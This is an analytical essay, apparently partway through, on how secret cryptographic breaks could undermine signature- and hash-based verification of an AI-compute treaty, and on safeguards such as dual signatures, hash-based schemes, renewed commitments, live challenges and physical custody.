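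Fabricated evidence is harder to use without revealing the break. The United States could compute the private key of a chip in a Chinese data centre and sign a report of forbidden training, but it would have to show that report to other governments. Chinese officials would know that the chip had not produced the report. They would probably suspect a stolen key first, then the algorithm, and they could replace both. They could also invite inspectors to examine the chip. Fabrication therefore makes most sense for a government that needs to make only one accusation, for example as an excuse to leave the treaty. A collision attack would not be enough to fabricate data matching hashes that China had honestly logged, because that requires a second-preimage attack.

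Reading inspection data leaves no trace, because the eavesdropper only copies encrypted traffic and decrypts it elsewhere. It can also store traffic today and decrypt it after finding a break. The most valuable target would be model weights on their way to the inspection cluster. The eavesdropper risks revealing the break only when it acts on what it learns, which is why Britain sent aircraft, as cover, to spot convoys it already knew about from decrypted Enigma messages.

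A government that secretly held a break would have a reason to stay in the treaty and ask for more inspections. That would confirm an old fear that verification is a form of spying. Allan Krass wrote in a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that the United States regarded promises to disarm without adequate controls as empty gestures, while the Soviet Union saw attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as little different from espionage.

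### How much do clean inspections prove?

Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side is cheating, and each inspection has a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheater. All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.

If the inspections are independent, a cheater passes three of them with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. An honest state always passes. After three clean inspections, the chance that the state is cheating is

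0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.00025,

or 0.025 per cent.

Now suppose 5 per cent of cheaters hold a break that hides them from every inspection. The probability that a cheater passes all three rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.05095. The chance of cheating after three clean inspections becomes

0.2 × 0.05095 / (0.2 × 0.05095 + 0.8) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.3 per cent, which is 50 times higher.

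| Clean inspections | Chance of cheating if no cheater holds a break | Chance of cheating if 5% of cheaters hold a break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.47% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.26% |
| 5 | 0.00025% | 1.23% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 1.23% |

Inspections after the third add little, because the first three have already ruled out nearly all the cheaters that inspections can catch. At that point, 98 per cent of the remaining chance of cheating comes from states that secretly hold a break.

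An average detection rate is misleading when inspections are repeated. A first inspection catches 85.5 per cent of all cheaters, but it misses every cheater who holds a break, and the next inspection will miss them too. An official who assumed an 85.5 per cent chance of detection each time would calculate a 0.08 per cent chance of cheating after three clean inspections, about one-sixteenth of the correct figure.

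The average is even less useful for judging deterrence, because a government deciding whether to cheat knows whether it has a break. If it has none, it faces a 99.9 per cent chance of discovery over three inspections, but if it has one, it can ignore them. Strict inspections therefore deter governments without a break, so a larger share of those that still cheat will have one. If that share were half instead of 5 per cent, the chance that a government with three clean inspections was cheating would be about 11 per cent.

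According to SIPRI, the two basic purposes of verification are to deter violations through a credible threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. A party that secretly held a break would have nothing to fear from inspections, but its clean reports would still build its rival's confidence. The rival might then relax its other monitoring.

The holder of the break cannot be sure that cheating will succeed. A large training run can take months, and the forgeries have to work throughout. The treaty partners might replace the algorithm for unrelated reasons, much as the German navy added a rotor to Enigma. The rival might also have found the same break and be looking for signs of its use. These risks would somewhat deter a cautious government, but the verifier cannot measure how much.

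### What if nobody holds a break?

The calculation uses only what officials believe about the other side, so the result is still 1.3 per cent if no break exists. Two honest governments could each pass every inspection and still be under suspicion.

Governments might well accept a 1.3 per cent chance of being deceived, but they would be less likely to accept 11 per cent if one successful violation could give a rival a lasting military advantage. Which estimate seems reasonable to each side depends on how likely it thinks the other is to have a break. Chinese officials know that Washington learned of undisclosed weaknesses from US companies in 2026. Even if Washington published some of those weaknesses, it couldn't prove that the list was complete. American officials can't rule out that a Chinese laboratory has made similar discoveries.

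Suspicion also reduces the credit a state gets for clean reports when it opens its data centres to signed monitoring, so it has less reason to be honest. Each side has more reason to prepare a forbidden training run in case the other has already started one, and those preparations would look like evidence of bad faith.

This problem predates AI treaties. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Jerry Leichter asked on a cryptography mailing list whether anyone could still imagine a test-ban treaty whose verification relied on cryptography. In *nuclear arming codes*, demonfighter6 (2014) replied that this was a psychological or political question. That is partly right, because neither side can settle the matter by calculation, but engineers can change how much each side has to take on trust, as some had already tried to do during the Cold War.

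### Gustavus Simmons and the test-ban sensors

Gustavus Simmons ran cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab. He and his colleagues spent nearly two decades on systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. Each superpower would have put seismic sensors on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the plan to put the sensors in steel tubes and seal them into boreholes with concrete. If anyone tried to dig a sensor out, it could record the vibrations from the digging.

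The data still had to travel through the host country to reach the monitoring country. The monitoring country wanted proof that the host had not altered the readings. The host wanted to read every message to make sure the sensor sent only seismic data. Ordinary encryption would have satisfied the monitoring country, but it would have prevented the host from reading the messages.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how to satisfy both. In one example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts the result with a secret key. The host receives a different key that can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so the host can read each message before passing it on. If the host alters an encrypted message, the chance that the result will still decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 65,536.

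Both sides had to trust the algorithm. If the host could compute the encryption key from the decryption key, it could replace the record of a nuclear explosion with a forged record that showed none. If the monitor knew of a special property of the algorithm, it could get information out by hiding it in messages that looked innocent.

The engineers also had to stop governments from falsely disowning signed messages. *Nuclear Command and Control* points out that a government could do this by claiming that the official who held the key had defected. Both sides therefore had to seal the sensor before it generated its own key. To guard against hidden functions in the equipment, one side would build several devices and the other would choose some to take apart. Such an inspection can reveal an altered circuit, but it would not reveal a mathematical weakness, because every genuine device would contain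 the same weak algorithm.

Later designs kept some of these features. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes the Red Box, a device that checks that readings come from genuine monitoring equipment and then signs them. The host reviews the signed data and can remove sensitive parts before forwarding the rest. The monitor can trust what it receives only if the host cannot forge the Red Box's signature.

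### The hidden channel in the missile plan

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman nuclear missiles without learning where they were. The United States would move about 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy all 1,000. Each silo would contain a sealed unit that reported whether a missile was present. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the Soviet Union would have needed signatures on these reports that it could check and the United States could not forge.

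Klaus Schmeh's *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) recounts that the sealed unit would have included a Soviet-built cryptographic module. Experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, where Simmons noticed that the module could hide extra information in its signatures. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify any of the 1,000 silos, so the Soviets could have found every missile.

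Simmons called such a hidden route a subliminal channel. In the simplest version, the sensor has two secret encryption keys instead of one. The keys encrypt the same message differently, but the host's key decrypts both results correctly. The host sees only the expected message, while the monitor can tell which key the sensor used and so learns one extra bit.

Signatures that contain a random number can hide much more. Simmons shows this with a scheme by Taher ElGamal, which works with a prime p, a public number w, a private key u and a public key k = w^u mod p. To sign a message m, the device does the following:

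1. It picks a random number r and computes x = w^r mod p.
2. It finds the y for which m = u·x + r·y modulo p − 1.
3. It sends m with the signature (x, y).

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that w^m = k^x · x^y modulo p. A dishonest device uses a hidden message as r. A recipient who knows the private key u can then recover the message by computing r = (m − u·x)/y modulo p − 1.

For example, if p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, then k = 17. To hide the number 3 in a signature on m = 9, the device computes x = 5³ = 10 modulo 23 and y = 9. Both sides of the public check equal 11, so the signature is valid. The recipient computes (9 − 7·10)/9 modulo 22 and gets 3.

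With a large prime, the host would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find r from x. Simmons concluded that detecting the channel was as hard as breaking the signature scheme. A host with a secret break could therefore recover the hidden numbers, but might not recognise them as messages if the device had encrypted them first. The same break would let the host forge reports that its silos were empty.

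The ECDSA signatures on today's attestation reports also contain a random number of about 256 bits, long enough to carry a complete AES key. A compromised chip could use one valid signature to leak the key that protects a model's weights, and an accomplice with an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt them. This attack requires control of the chip's signing code or circuits, but no mathematical break. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends avoiding this hidden channel by using a signature scheme without random choices, such as a deterministic form of RSA.

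The account of the missile plan relies largely on Simmons's own recollections from about 20 years later. ScienceBlogs reports that some of the original sketches no longer made sense even to Simmons, and that a reader doubted the account of the treaty behind the plan. The NSA reportedly accepted that the hidden channel could work in theory but thought it would have been easy to prevent. The United States abandoned the plan because of its cost. Anyone can check the ElGamal version of the attack, whatever the details of the original plan.

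Simmons's work also shows how quickly an algorithm can fail. He had based his most practical example on a new signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir. John Pollard broke that scheme in the week after Simmons presented the paper. A treaty that had adopted it would have needed a replacement almost immediately.

### Choosing algorithms with a rival

Two governments that agree on a single algorithm both have to rely on it, even if only one knows of a flaw, and their negotiations may not reveal that flaw. If China proposes an algorithm that the United States can secretly break, American negotiators who want to cheat will accept it. Objecting would give Chinese mathematicians a hint about where to look. Agreement between the two sides' experts is therefore weak evidence that neither side knows of a flaw.

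A government that secretly knows an algorithm is weak has a reason to avoid it if it wants verification to work, because its rival may find the same flaw and use it. It could propose another algorithm and give speed or convenience as the reason. The NSA did something similar when it helped protect DES against an attack it wanted to keep secret. The other side has no way to tell such a proposal from an attempt to introduce a weakness.

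Simmons eventually found a way for the parties to avoid trusting the same algorithm. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he proposed passing the data through a chain of two or more authentication channels, with each participant contributing one. Each participant has to trust only the channel it contributed. A forger would need every participant to cooperate, and none of the data has to be kept secret from any of them. The design can also convince third parties that the data are authentic.

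For AI chips, each report could carry two signatures, one made with an algorithm chosen by the United States and one with an algorithm chosen by China. The verifier would accept the report only if both were valid. If the United States secretly knew how to break its own algorithm, it would still have to break the Chinese one to forge a report, so Chinese officials would not have to trust the American algorithm.

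The two algorithms need to depend on different mathematics. China's standard signature algorithm, SM2, uses elliptic curves, as ECDSA does, so a fast method for computing discrete logarithms could defeat both. China's hash function, SM3, resembles SHA-256 in its design, so progress in breaking one might help break the other. A lattice-based signature and a hash-based signature would be less likely to fail together.

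Letting each side choose an algorithm also brings back the hidden channel. In the missile plan, the Soviet Union needed its own module to rule out American forgery, but that module could have leaked the silos' locations. A treaty could let each government choose its own mathematics but require a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. The other side could then check that a signature could not carry hidden information, provided that the uniqueness did not depend on a property that someone had secretly broken. The parties would also have to generate any fixed constants jointly, because control over a constant made Dual EC dangerous.

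If all the members of a large treaty checked data with the same secret key, any of them could use that key to forge data. Public-key signatures avoid this, and *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia report, recommended public-key methods for multilateral monitoring. But if a treaty had fifty members, each government would be unlikely to sign every report with an algorithm of its own choice. Most would have to trust an algorithm that another country had selected, or rely on an ally's choice.

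### What do AI verification proposals assume about states?

Proposals for verifying AI agreements already account for capable and dishonest governments. Scher and Thiergart consider a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, and treat well-resourced states as the main threat. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against such attackers. Baker and colleagues similarly require verification to work even against a state determined to hide its violations.

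These proposals focus mostly on hardware and software. The research challenges that Baker and colleagues highlight in their summary include checking that a chip matches its published design, building tamper-proof enclosures, and detecting programs written to fool inspectors. None of them concerns the failure of a cryptographic algorithm. Assuming that states are powerful does not by itself cover this case, because a state with a secret break can cheat without tampering with the hardware or software.

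Independent evidence offers the best protection against an unknown break. Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence together have a 50 per cent chance of exposing any cheater between inspections, whether or not it holds a break. In the earlier example, the chance that a government is cheating after three clean rounds would fall from 1.3 to 0.16 per cent. A government with a break would also face an 87.5 per cent chance of exposure over the three rounds, so it would again have a strong reason not to cheat.

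A government caught using a secret break to falsify chip reports could lose a source of intelligence as well as its standing in the treaty. Once investigators had shown that thousands of cryptographically valid reports were false, other states might suspect the algorithm and replace it everywhere. The government would then no longer be able to read foreign military and diplomatic traffic that used the same mathematics. Many governments might therefore decide that their break was more useful for espionage than for hiding a training run.

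The 50 per cent figure may be too optimistic. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The layers are also less independent than they appear. A power meter that sends readings to a foreign capital needs to sign them, as a test-ban seismometer did, so someone who can forge signatures may be able to falsify both the chip reports and the power readings. A break in encryption could also expose a whistleblower who contacts inspectors over the internet.

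Physical access avoids some of these shared weaknesses. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, arms controllers eventually replaced the idea of signed silo reports with a simpler one, in which Soviet officials could name 20 silos and the Americans would uncover them for Soviet satellites to photograph. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors inside a data centre can often replace technical checks.

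Access for inspectors would matter most when a witness or a local power reading contradicted a set of valid signatures. If officials always believed the signatures, they could not use the other evidence to catch a government with a secret break. A treaty could instead let inspectors visit whenever the signatures and other evidence conflict. The government might refuse to admit them, but Baker and colleagues suggest the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

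## Which safeguards would outlast a break?

Several safeguards would survive the failure of any one algorithm, and a few don't rely on unproven mathematics. The most durable ones are also the least convenient, because they require on-site inspectors or hand-carried keys.

| Safeguard | Break it survives | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures from different mathematical families | Failure of either algorithm | Larger reports and slower signing | Theft of both keys from one chip |
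| Two hashes of every file | Collisions in either function | A second pass over the data | Less extra strength than the length suggests |
| Hash-based signatures | Failure of lattices, elliptic curves and RSA | Large signatures or a limited number of them | Failure of the hash function |
| Replaceable algorithms | A public break, after a delay | Spare capacity in every chip | Secret breaks and permanent code |
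| Renewed commitments | Later failure of the old hash function | Keeping and rehashing old files | Collisions that someone prepared earlier |
| Live challenges | Failure of the Fiat-Shamir transform | A session with each verifier | Failure of the proof's commitments |
| Sealed copies and one-time keys | Failure of any algorithm | Guards, visits and physical delivery | Tampering and theft |

### Two signatures on every report

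For the paired signatures suggested earlier for a treaty between the United States and China, chips could use the lattice-based ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA, which NIST also standardised in 2024.

The verifier must require both the conventional and the post-quantum signature. NIST's draft rules for federal identity cards support both kinds of credential side by side so that old equipment keeps working, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*, but a verifier that accepts either one alone is only as secure as the weaker. The two algorithms also should not sign the same SHA-256 hash of a report, because a single collision would then defeat both.

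Larger signatures are a minor problem. An ECDSA signature on a 384-bit curve takes 96 bytes, the strongest version of ML-DSA takes 4,627, and SLH-DSA takes at least 7,856. A data centre can easily send that much, but slow signing is a problem for location checks. The most compact version of SLH-DSA needs around 200 milliseconds on an ordinary processor core. In that time light could travel to a point 30,000 kilometres away and back, so the check would no longer rule out any location on Earth.

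Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way around slow signatures in 1993. Adapted to chips, it would work as follows:

1. The chip picks a random secret s and sends the landmark server a commitment to it.
2. The server sends a random number r and starts its clock.
3. The chip immediately returns H(s, r), which takes microseconds to compute, and the server stops the clock.
4. The chip reveals s and signs s and r together, taking as long as it needs.

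A stand-in server near the landmark cannot answer in time because it doesn't have s. The owner could extract s by sending the chip a false challenge first, but the chip would then sign the false challenge instead of the real one, r.

Double signatures do little against physical attacks, since someone who can read one key out of a chip can probably read the other. Requiring two compliance proofs from different proof systems has a similar limit, because both proofs would usually depend on the Fiat-Shamir transform and on the same description of the test. It would also roughly double the computation needed for proving.

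### Two hashes of every file

A developer could commit to a file using two hashes, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256. A different file could then pass as the original only if it matched both hashes. SHA3-256 has a different internal design, so an advance in attacking SHA-256 would probably not apply to it.

The combined value has 512 bits, and an ideal hash of that length would take about 2^256 attempts to collide. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that the real figure is far lower. His method exploits the way SHA-256 processes a file block by block:

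1. The attacker finds two different blocks that lead to the same internal state, which takes about 2^128 steps.
2. Starting from that state, the attacker finds another such pair, and continues until there are 128 pairs.
3. Choosing one block from each pair gives 2^128 different files, all with the same SHA-256 hash.
4. So many files form about 2^255 pairs, so two of them probably have the same SHA3-256 hash as well.

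Finding the block pairs takes 128 × 2^128 = 2^135 steps, and hashing the files at most roughly doubles that. The second hash therefore adds roughly 8 bits of collision security instead of 128.

For a treaty, the main benefit of a second hash function is protection if the first one fails. If SHA-256 collisions became easy, an attacker who could do no better than trial and error against SHA3-256 would still need about 2^128 attempts to find two files that match under both. The second hash adds little protection once both functions are weak. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that secures websites, combined MD5 and SHA-1 in this way. With Joux's method, 64 successive SHA-1 collisions would give an attacker enough files to find a pair that also collides under MD5. At $11,000 per SHA-1 collision, the 64 collisions would cost about $700,000.

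Designers should also avoid feeding one hash into the other. Computing SHA3-256 of a file's SHA-256 hash gives no protection, because two files with the same SHA-256 hash always produce the same final hash.

### What hash-based signatures still assume

Leslie Lamport described the simplest hash-based signature in 1979. For each of the 256 bits in a message's hash, the signer generates two random values, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals the value for each bit. Forging a signature on a different message requires at least one value that the signer kept secret, so the forger has to invert the hash function.

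Each such key is safe for only one message, because a second signature reveals more of the secret values. LMS and XMSS, two standard schemes, therefore put many one-time public keys into a Merkle tree and publish its root. A tree with about a million keys would last two years if a chip signed one report a minute. An owner who could reset the chip's count of used keys might forge a report by making the chip reuse a key.

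SLH-DSA needs no counter, but its signatures are larger and slower. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an April 2026 draft of further versions of the scheme, for keys that make a limited number of signatures.

Hash-based signature schemes such as SLH-DSA would survive a break of lattice, elliptic-curve or RSA cryptography, but they still need a hash function that resists preimage and second-preimage attacks. SLH-DSA also avoids depending on collision resistance against outsiders by adding a random string before it hashes a message, so an outsider cannot prepare a colliding pair. But a dishonest signer can choose that string, so a developer with a collision attack could make one signature that is valid for two different declarations and show each declaration to a different audience.

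Hash-based signatures suit firmware and operating licences best, because a manufacturer or regulator signs relatively few of them and does so on well-guarded equipment. The NSA's list of approved algorithms reflects this, with LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware and the strongest version of ML-DSA for general use (Stern, 2026).

### Why post-quantum standards need alternatives

Moving to post-quantum algorithms would protect chip reports from quantum computers and, according to the companies, from the undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026. It would also concentrate the risk, because the approved algorithms for exchanging keys and signing general messages on national security systems both use structured lattices. Anthropic's November papers raised long-term doubts about these lattices.

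The security analysis for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, stated that the best known attacks made no use of the lattice's structure (quoted in The cr.yp.to blog, 2026). That is still true at the sizes people use. But the lack of a useful attack on the structure is weaker evidence of security for a young algorithm than for an old one. In *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025) call all of NIST's selections new and young constructions, even where the underlying problems are old, and recall that researchers broke SIKE only weeks after NIST advanced it to another round.

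The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. It has also asked NIST to prioritize more varied public-key systems, even if some efficiency is lost, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Some alternatives are on the way. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. Now that HAWK is out of NIST's signature competition, none of the remaining candidates uses lattices.

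Governments disagree about hybrids. *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders* reports that in early 2025 Germany's security agency, the BSI, recommended pairing lattice algorithms with others, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw hybrids as a faster route to the goal of using post-quantum algorithms alone. NIST permits combining conventional and post-quantum encryption, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* describes as more conservative but requiring more computing power.

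For AI verification, the German position is more convincing, because the extra computation is tiny compared with running a model and one undetected forgery could hide a forbidden training run. As the second signature alongside ML-DSA, ECDSA would add little if a large enough quantum computer were built or if the undisclosed weaknesses affect elliptic curves, but SLH-DSA would remain useful in either case.

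### Replacing an algorithm inside a chip

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it. Chips limit it because the factory fixes some parts permanently:

- Read-only memory holds the code that checks the signature on the first piece of firmware.
- Fuses, which the factory can set only once, hold a hash of the manufacturer's public key.
- Other fuses hold the secret from which the chip derives its own signing key.

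Suppose the chip's permanent code can check only ECDSA signatures. An update could let the chip sign its reports with SLH-DSA, but anyone who could forge ECDSA signatures could still load altered firmware that signs false reports.

Some open designs for roots of trust now support post-quantum algorithms. The first version of Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, could check firmware with LMS, and the second added circuits for ML-DSA and ML-KEM. OpenTitan, which Google developed with several partners, can use SLH-DSA to check the first software it loads. These designs help future chips, but the processors and GPUs now in data centres sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, so their owners may have to replace them if ECDSA is broken. At roughly $25,000 per chip, replacing 100,000 would cost about $2.5 billion.

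A manufacturer could prepare for a break by giving each chip a spare hash-based key and recording the key's public half at the factory. If ECDSA later failed, the verifier would already know which spare key belonged to which chip.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to list the algorithms they depend on, including those that check firmware, and to plan for replacing hardware. It gave priority to firmware signatures and roots of trust, which may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", as MeriTalk reports. It also said new equipment should have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. The advice is for military and intelligence systems, but it applies equally well to AI chips.

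The June 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* sets US deadlines for the most important federal systems outside national security. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* gives the dates for national security systems, and MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* gives NIST's schedule for retiring older algorithms.

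| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2027 | New national security systems must use approved quantum-resistant algorithms |
| End of 2030 | The most important federal systems must use post-quantum key exchange |
| After 2030 | NIST discourages RSA and elliptic curves but still allows them |
| End of 2031 | The most important federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | All national security systems must be quantum-resistant |
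| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows RSA and elliptic curves to protect new data |

The order also directs officials to propose a rule requiring many federal contractors to follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030. By March 2027, agencies must publish guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. Such lists would help a verifier check whether its chips, sensors and servers all depend on one algorithm.

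NIST said on 3 December that it would publish a faster timetable for phasing out quantum-vulnerable cryptography, but it gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Past transitions have taken 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. AI chips could switch sooner because owners replace them more often than power stations or banking systems, but only if manufacturers put the new checks into the permanent code of the next generations.

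The US order puts key exchange before signatures. A verifier has reason to put signatures first, because forgery threatens it more than eavesdropping does and signatures are harder to replace. Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* notes that signatures are used in software, devices, certificates and contracts, and that owners may have to sign some of these again.

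### Renewing commitments before a hash function fails

Replacing a hash function protects new records but leaves old ones under the weak function. The parties can carry those records over if they act while second preimages are still infeasible. For a stored model or transcript, the steps are:

1. The developer loads the original file into a computing cluster that both sides trust.
2. The cluster checks the file against the old hash and looks for signs of known collision attacks.
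3. The cluster computes a new hash of the whole file together with its old hash, signatures and timestamps. A fresh random string, placed first, keeps the contents hidden.
4. A timestamping service that does not depend on the weak algorithm records the new hash.
5. Each party stores a copy of the receipt, and only then does the verifier stop accepting the old hash by itself.

If only the old hash were rehashed, two files that shared it would also share the new hash, so step 3 hashes the file itself. The Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 internet standard, also requires the owner to rehash the original data if the hash function is weakening. If only the signature on a timestamp is weakening, a new timestamp on the old receipt is enough.

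Renewing the hashes would take little computing. One processor core working at two gigabytes a second could hash a thousand checkpoints of two terabytes each in about 12 days, and the work is easy to split across cores. Storage is the harder requirement, because nobody can renew a hash once the owner has deleted the original file. A treaty would therefore have to specify how long developers must keep checkpoints and data.

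If a false file already has the same old hash as the true one, renewal cannot expose it unless the check in step 2 detects the collision attack. Renewing early reduces this risk because it leaves less time to find collisions, so the parties should start when a theoretical attack appears rather than wait for a practical one.

### Live challenges instead of one-message proofs

Live challenges from the verifier remove the dependence on the Fiat-Shamir transform, although a cheater could still break the proof's commitments.

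The main drawback is delay. A proof with 1,000 layers and 40 rounds per layer needs 40,000 challenges. If each exchange between Washington and Beijing took 0.2 seconds, the delays would total a little over two hours, which is tolerable for an important model. But only the government that chose the challenges could trust the record. Several governments could instead contribute to each random challenge, so that each would need to trust only its own contribution. At one challenge a minute, the proof would take about four weeks.

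A less demanding compromise keeps the one-message proof but has the verifier send a random string k after the developer has fixed the circuit and all its inputs. Every challenge is then a hash that includes k. The circuit in the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues has to compute its own challenge, which it could not do without k. This would block the published attack, but nobody has proved that it stops every related one, and the developer could still try different messages after learning k. It is a useful extra precaution for routine checks, with full live sessions reserved for the few proofs that matter most.

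Once the developer has committed to a transcript of the training run, officials from both sides could roll dice in the same room to choose 100 segments to repeat.

### Evidence that needs no suspect algorithm

If no hash function seemed trustworthy, the parties could use physical custody instead of commitments. The developer would copy its checkpoints onto drives, and both sides would seal the drives in a guarded room at the developer's site. A thousand checkpoints of two terabytes each would fit on 100 drives of 20 terabytes. At an inspection, a trusted cluster would compare the deployed model with the sealed copy byte by byte, which would expose the model swap described earlier. The remaining risks are that someone tampers with the seals or steals the drives, and a developer may reasonably worry about theft.

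Sensor readings need protection from tampering as they leave the building, and one way to provide it doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter developed practical authentication codes of this kind around 1980. In the simplest version, an inspector loads a sensor with secret random numbers and keeps a copy. For each reading m, the sensor takes two unused numbers, a and b, and sends m with the tag a·m + b, modulo a prime p.

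For example, with p = 101, a = 7 and b = 20, a power reading of 12 gets the tag 3. An owner who wants to change the reading to 13 needs the tag 10, which is 3 + a. The reading 12 and the tag 3 are consistent with every possible a, so even an owner with unlimited computing power could only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a 128-bit prime, the chance is about 1 in 2^128.

Each reading uses up 32 bytes of key. One reading a minute for ten years would need about 168 megabytes, which fits on a small memory card. The inspector has to deliver the card, and the key has to stay secret inside the sensor, so physical attacks remain possible. The verifier knows the key and could forge readings, so the tags cannot prove to a third country that a reading is genuine.

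A power reading shows how much work a data centre did but not whether the work was allowed. Physical evidence can therefore reveal a large undeclared run more easily than a forbidden dataset inside a declared one.

### Do the six layers fail independently?

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". The table shows how far that would hold if the signature or hash algorithm that the whole system uses were broken.

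| Layer | What it would lose | What it could do without the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Trust in software, reports and logs | Almost nothing |
| Network taps | Hashed traffic records and authentic remote reports | Measure traffic volumes for inspectors to read on site |
| Analog sensors and repeated work | Authentic remote readings and hashed checkpoints | Use one-time keys and sealed copies |
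| Whistleblowers | Safe contact over the internet, if encryption or server certificates fail | Meet inspectors in person |
| Interviews | Very little | Continue |
| National intelligence | Confidence in signed documents that agents obtain | Continue, with other evidence |

By default, one break could disable all three technical layers together. The other three layers rely on people, and Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Suppose, for illustration, that each technical layer misses 10 per cent of violations and each personnel layer misses 60 per cent. If all six were independent, together they would miss about 0.02 per cent of violations (0.1³ × 0.6³). If a break disabled the technical layers, the remaining three would miss about 22 per cent (0.6³).

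The layers make independent observations but rely on shared methods to get their evidence to the verifier. Systems designed for redundancy can have the same flaw. NEC and IBM Japan recently combined post-quantum cryptography with quantum key distribution, which exchanges keys using quantum physics. Biometric Update reports that both parties still proved their identities with ML-DSA certificates. Someone able to forge those signatures might therefore have impersonated either party despite the two key exchanges.

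A designer could restore much of the technical layers' independence by giving each one different cryptography. Chips could use ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, network taps could record two hashes, and power sensors could use one-time keys. The trusted clusters also need protection, because taps and sensors both rely on them for analysis. If a forged signature could load false software onto a cluster, both layers would fail at once.

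This approach also has advantages in cost and timing. Baker and colleagues expect that external taps and sensors could be added to some existing chips, while insecure chips may need replacing. Personnel programmes need the least preparation, so the parties to a treaty could start them before relying on any new hardware.

### What could a treaty specify in advance?

After a break, governments would find it hard to agree on a response because one side might benefit from delay. They could agree beforehand on what would trigger a switch to new cryptography, who must report a weakness, and how inspections would continue in the meantime.

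The thresholds below are illustrations and do not come from an existing proposal.

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| A credible but unconfirmed attack on a full algorithm | Extra inspections, and a joint expert report within 60 days |
| A confirmed attack that leaves less than 100 bits of security | Renewal of old commitments and replacement within two years |
| A working forgery or collision, or less than 80 bits of security | Immediate loss of trust in the algorithm and fallback inspections |
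| A request from any party, without a reason | Replacement from an approved list within a year |

Unconfirmed claims of a break need their own rule because experts can take months to settle them. In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry answered with a theorem that appears to block his approach, but Simon was still revising his paper in October, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026). Extra inspections are a proportionate response to such claims, because waiting for experts to agree could take too long and replacing every chip after each claim would waste billions.

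Replacing algorithms in response to public evidence of a break doesn't help when one state keeps the break secret, but replacing them on a fixed schedule might retire the broken algorithm by chance. If a government could request a replacement without giving a reason, it could retire an algorithm it knew to be weak without explaining the attack. The other party could choose the replacement from the approved list, so that the government making the request couldn't steer it towards another weak algorithm.

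This would require several acceptable algorithms, which conflicts with some current policy. The US order directs officials to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's standards, and LaMacchia and colleagues warn that diverging national standards would complicate the private sector's work. Common standards are cheaper and easier to test. A treaty could keep those benefits by setting one report format that allows more than one signature algorithm.

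A duty to report weaknesses would be hard to enforce against intelligence agencies but could work better for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, but a treaty partner had no right to be told. A joint technical body could receive the name of the affected algorithm and an estimate of how much computation the attack needs, while the method stayed secret. Other researchers would know where to look from the name alone, so the body would need few members and a short deadline for acting on each report.

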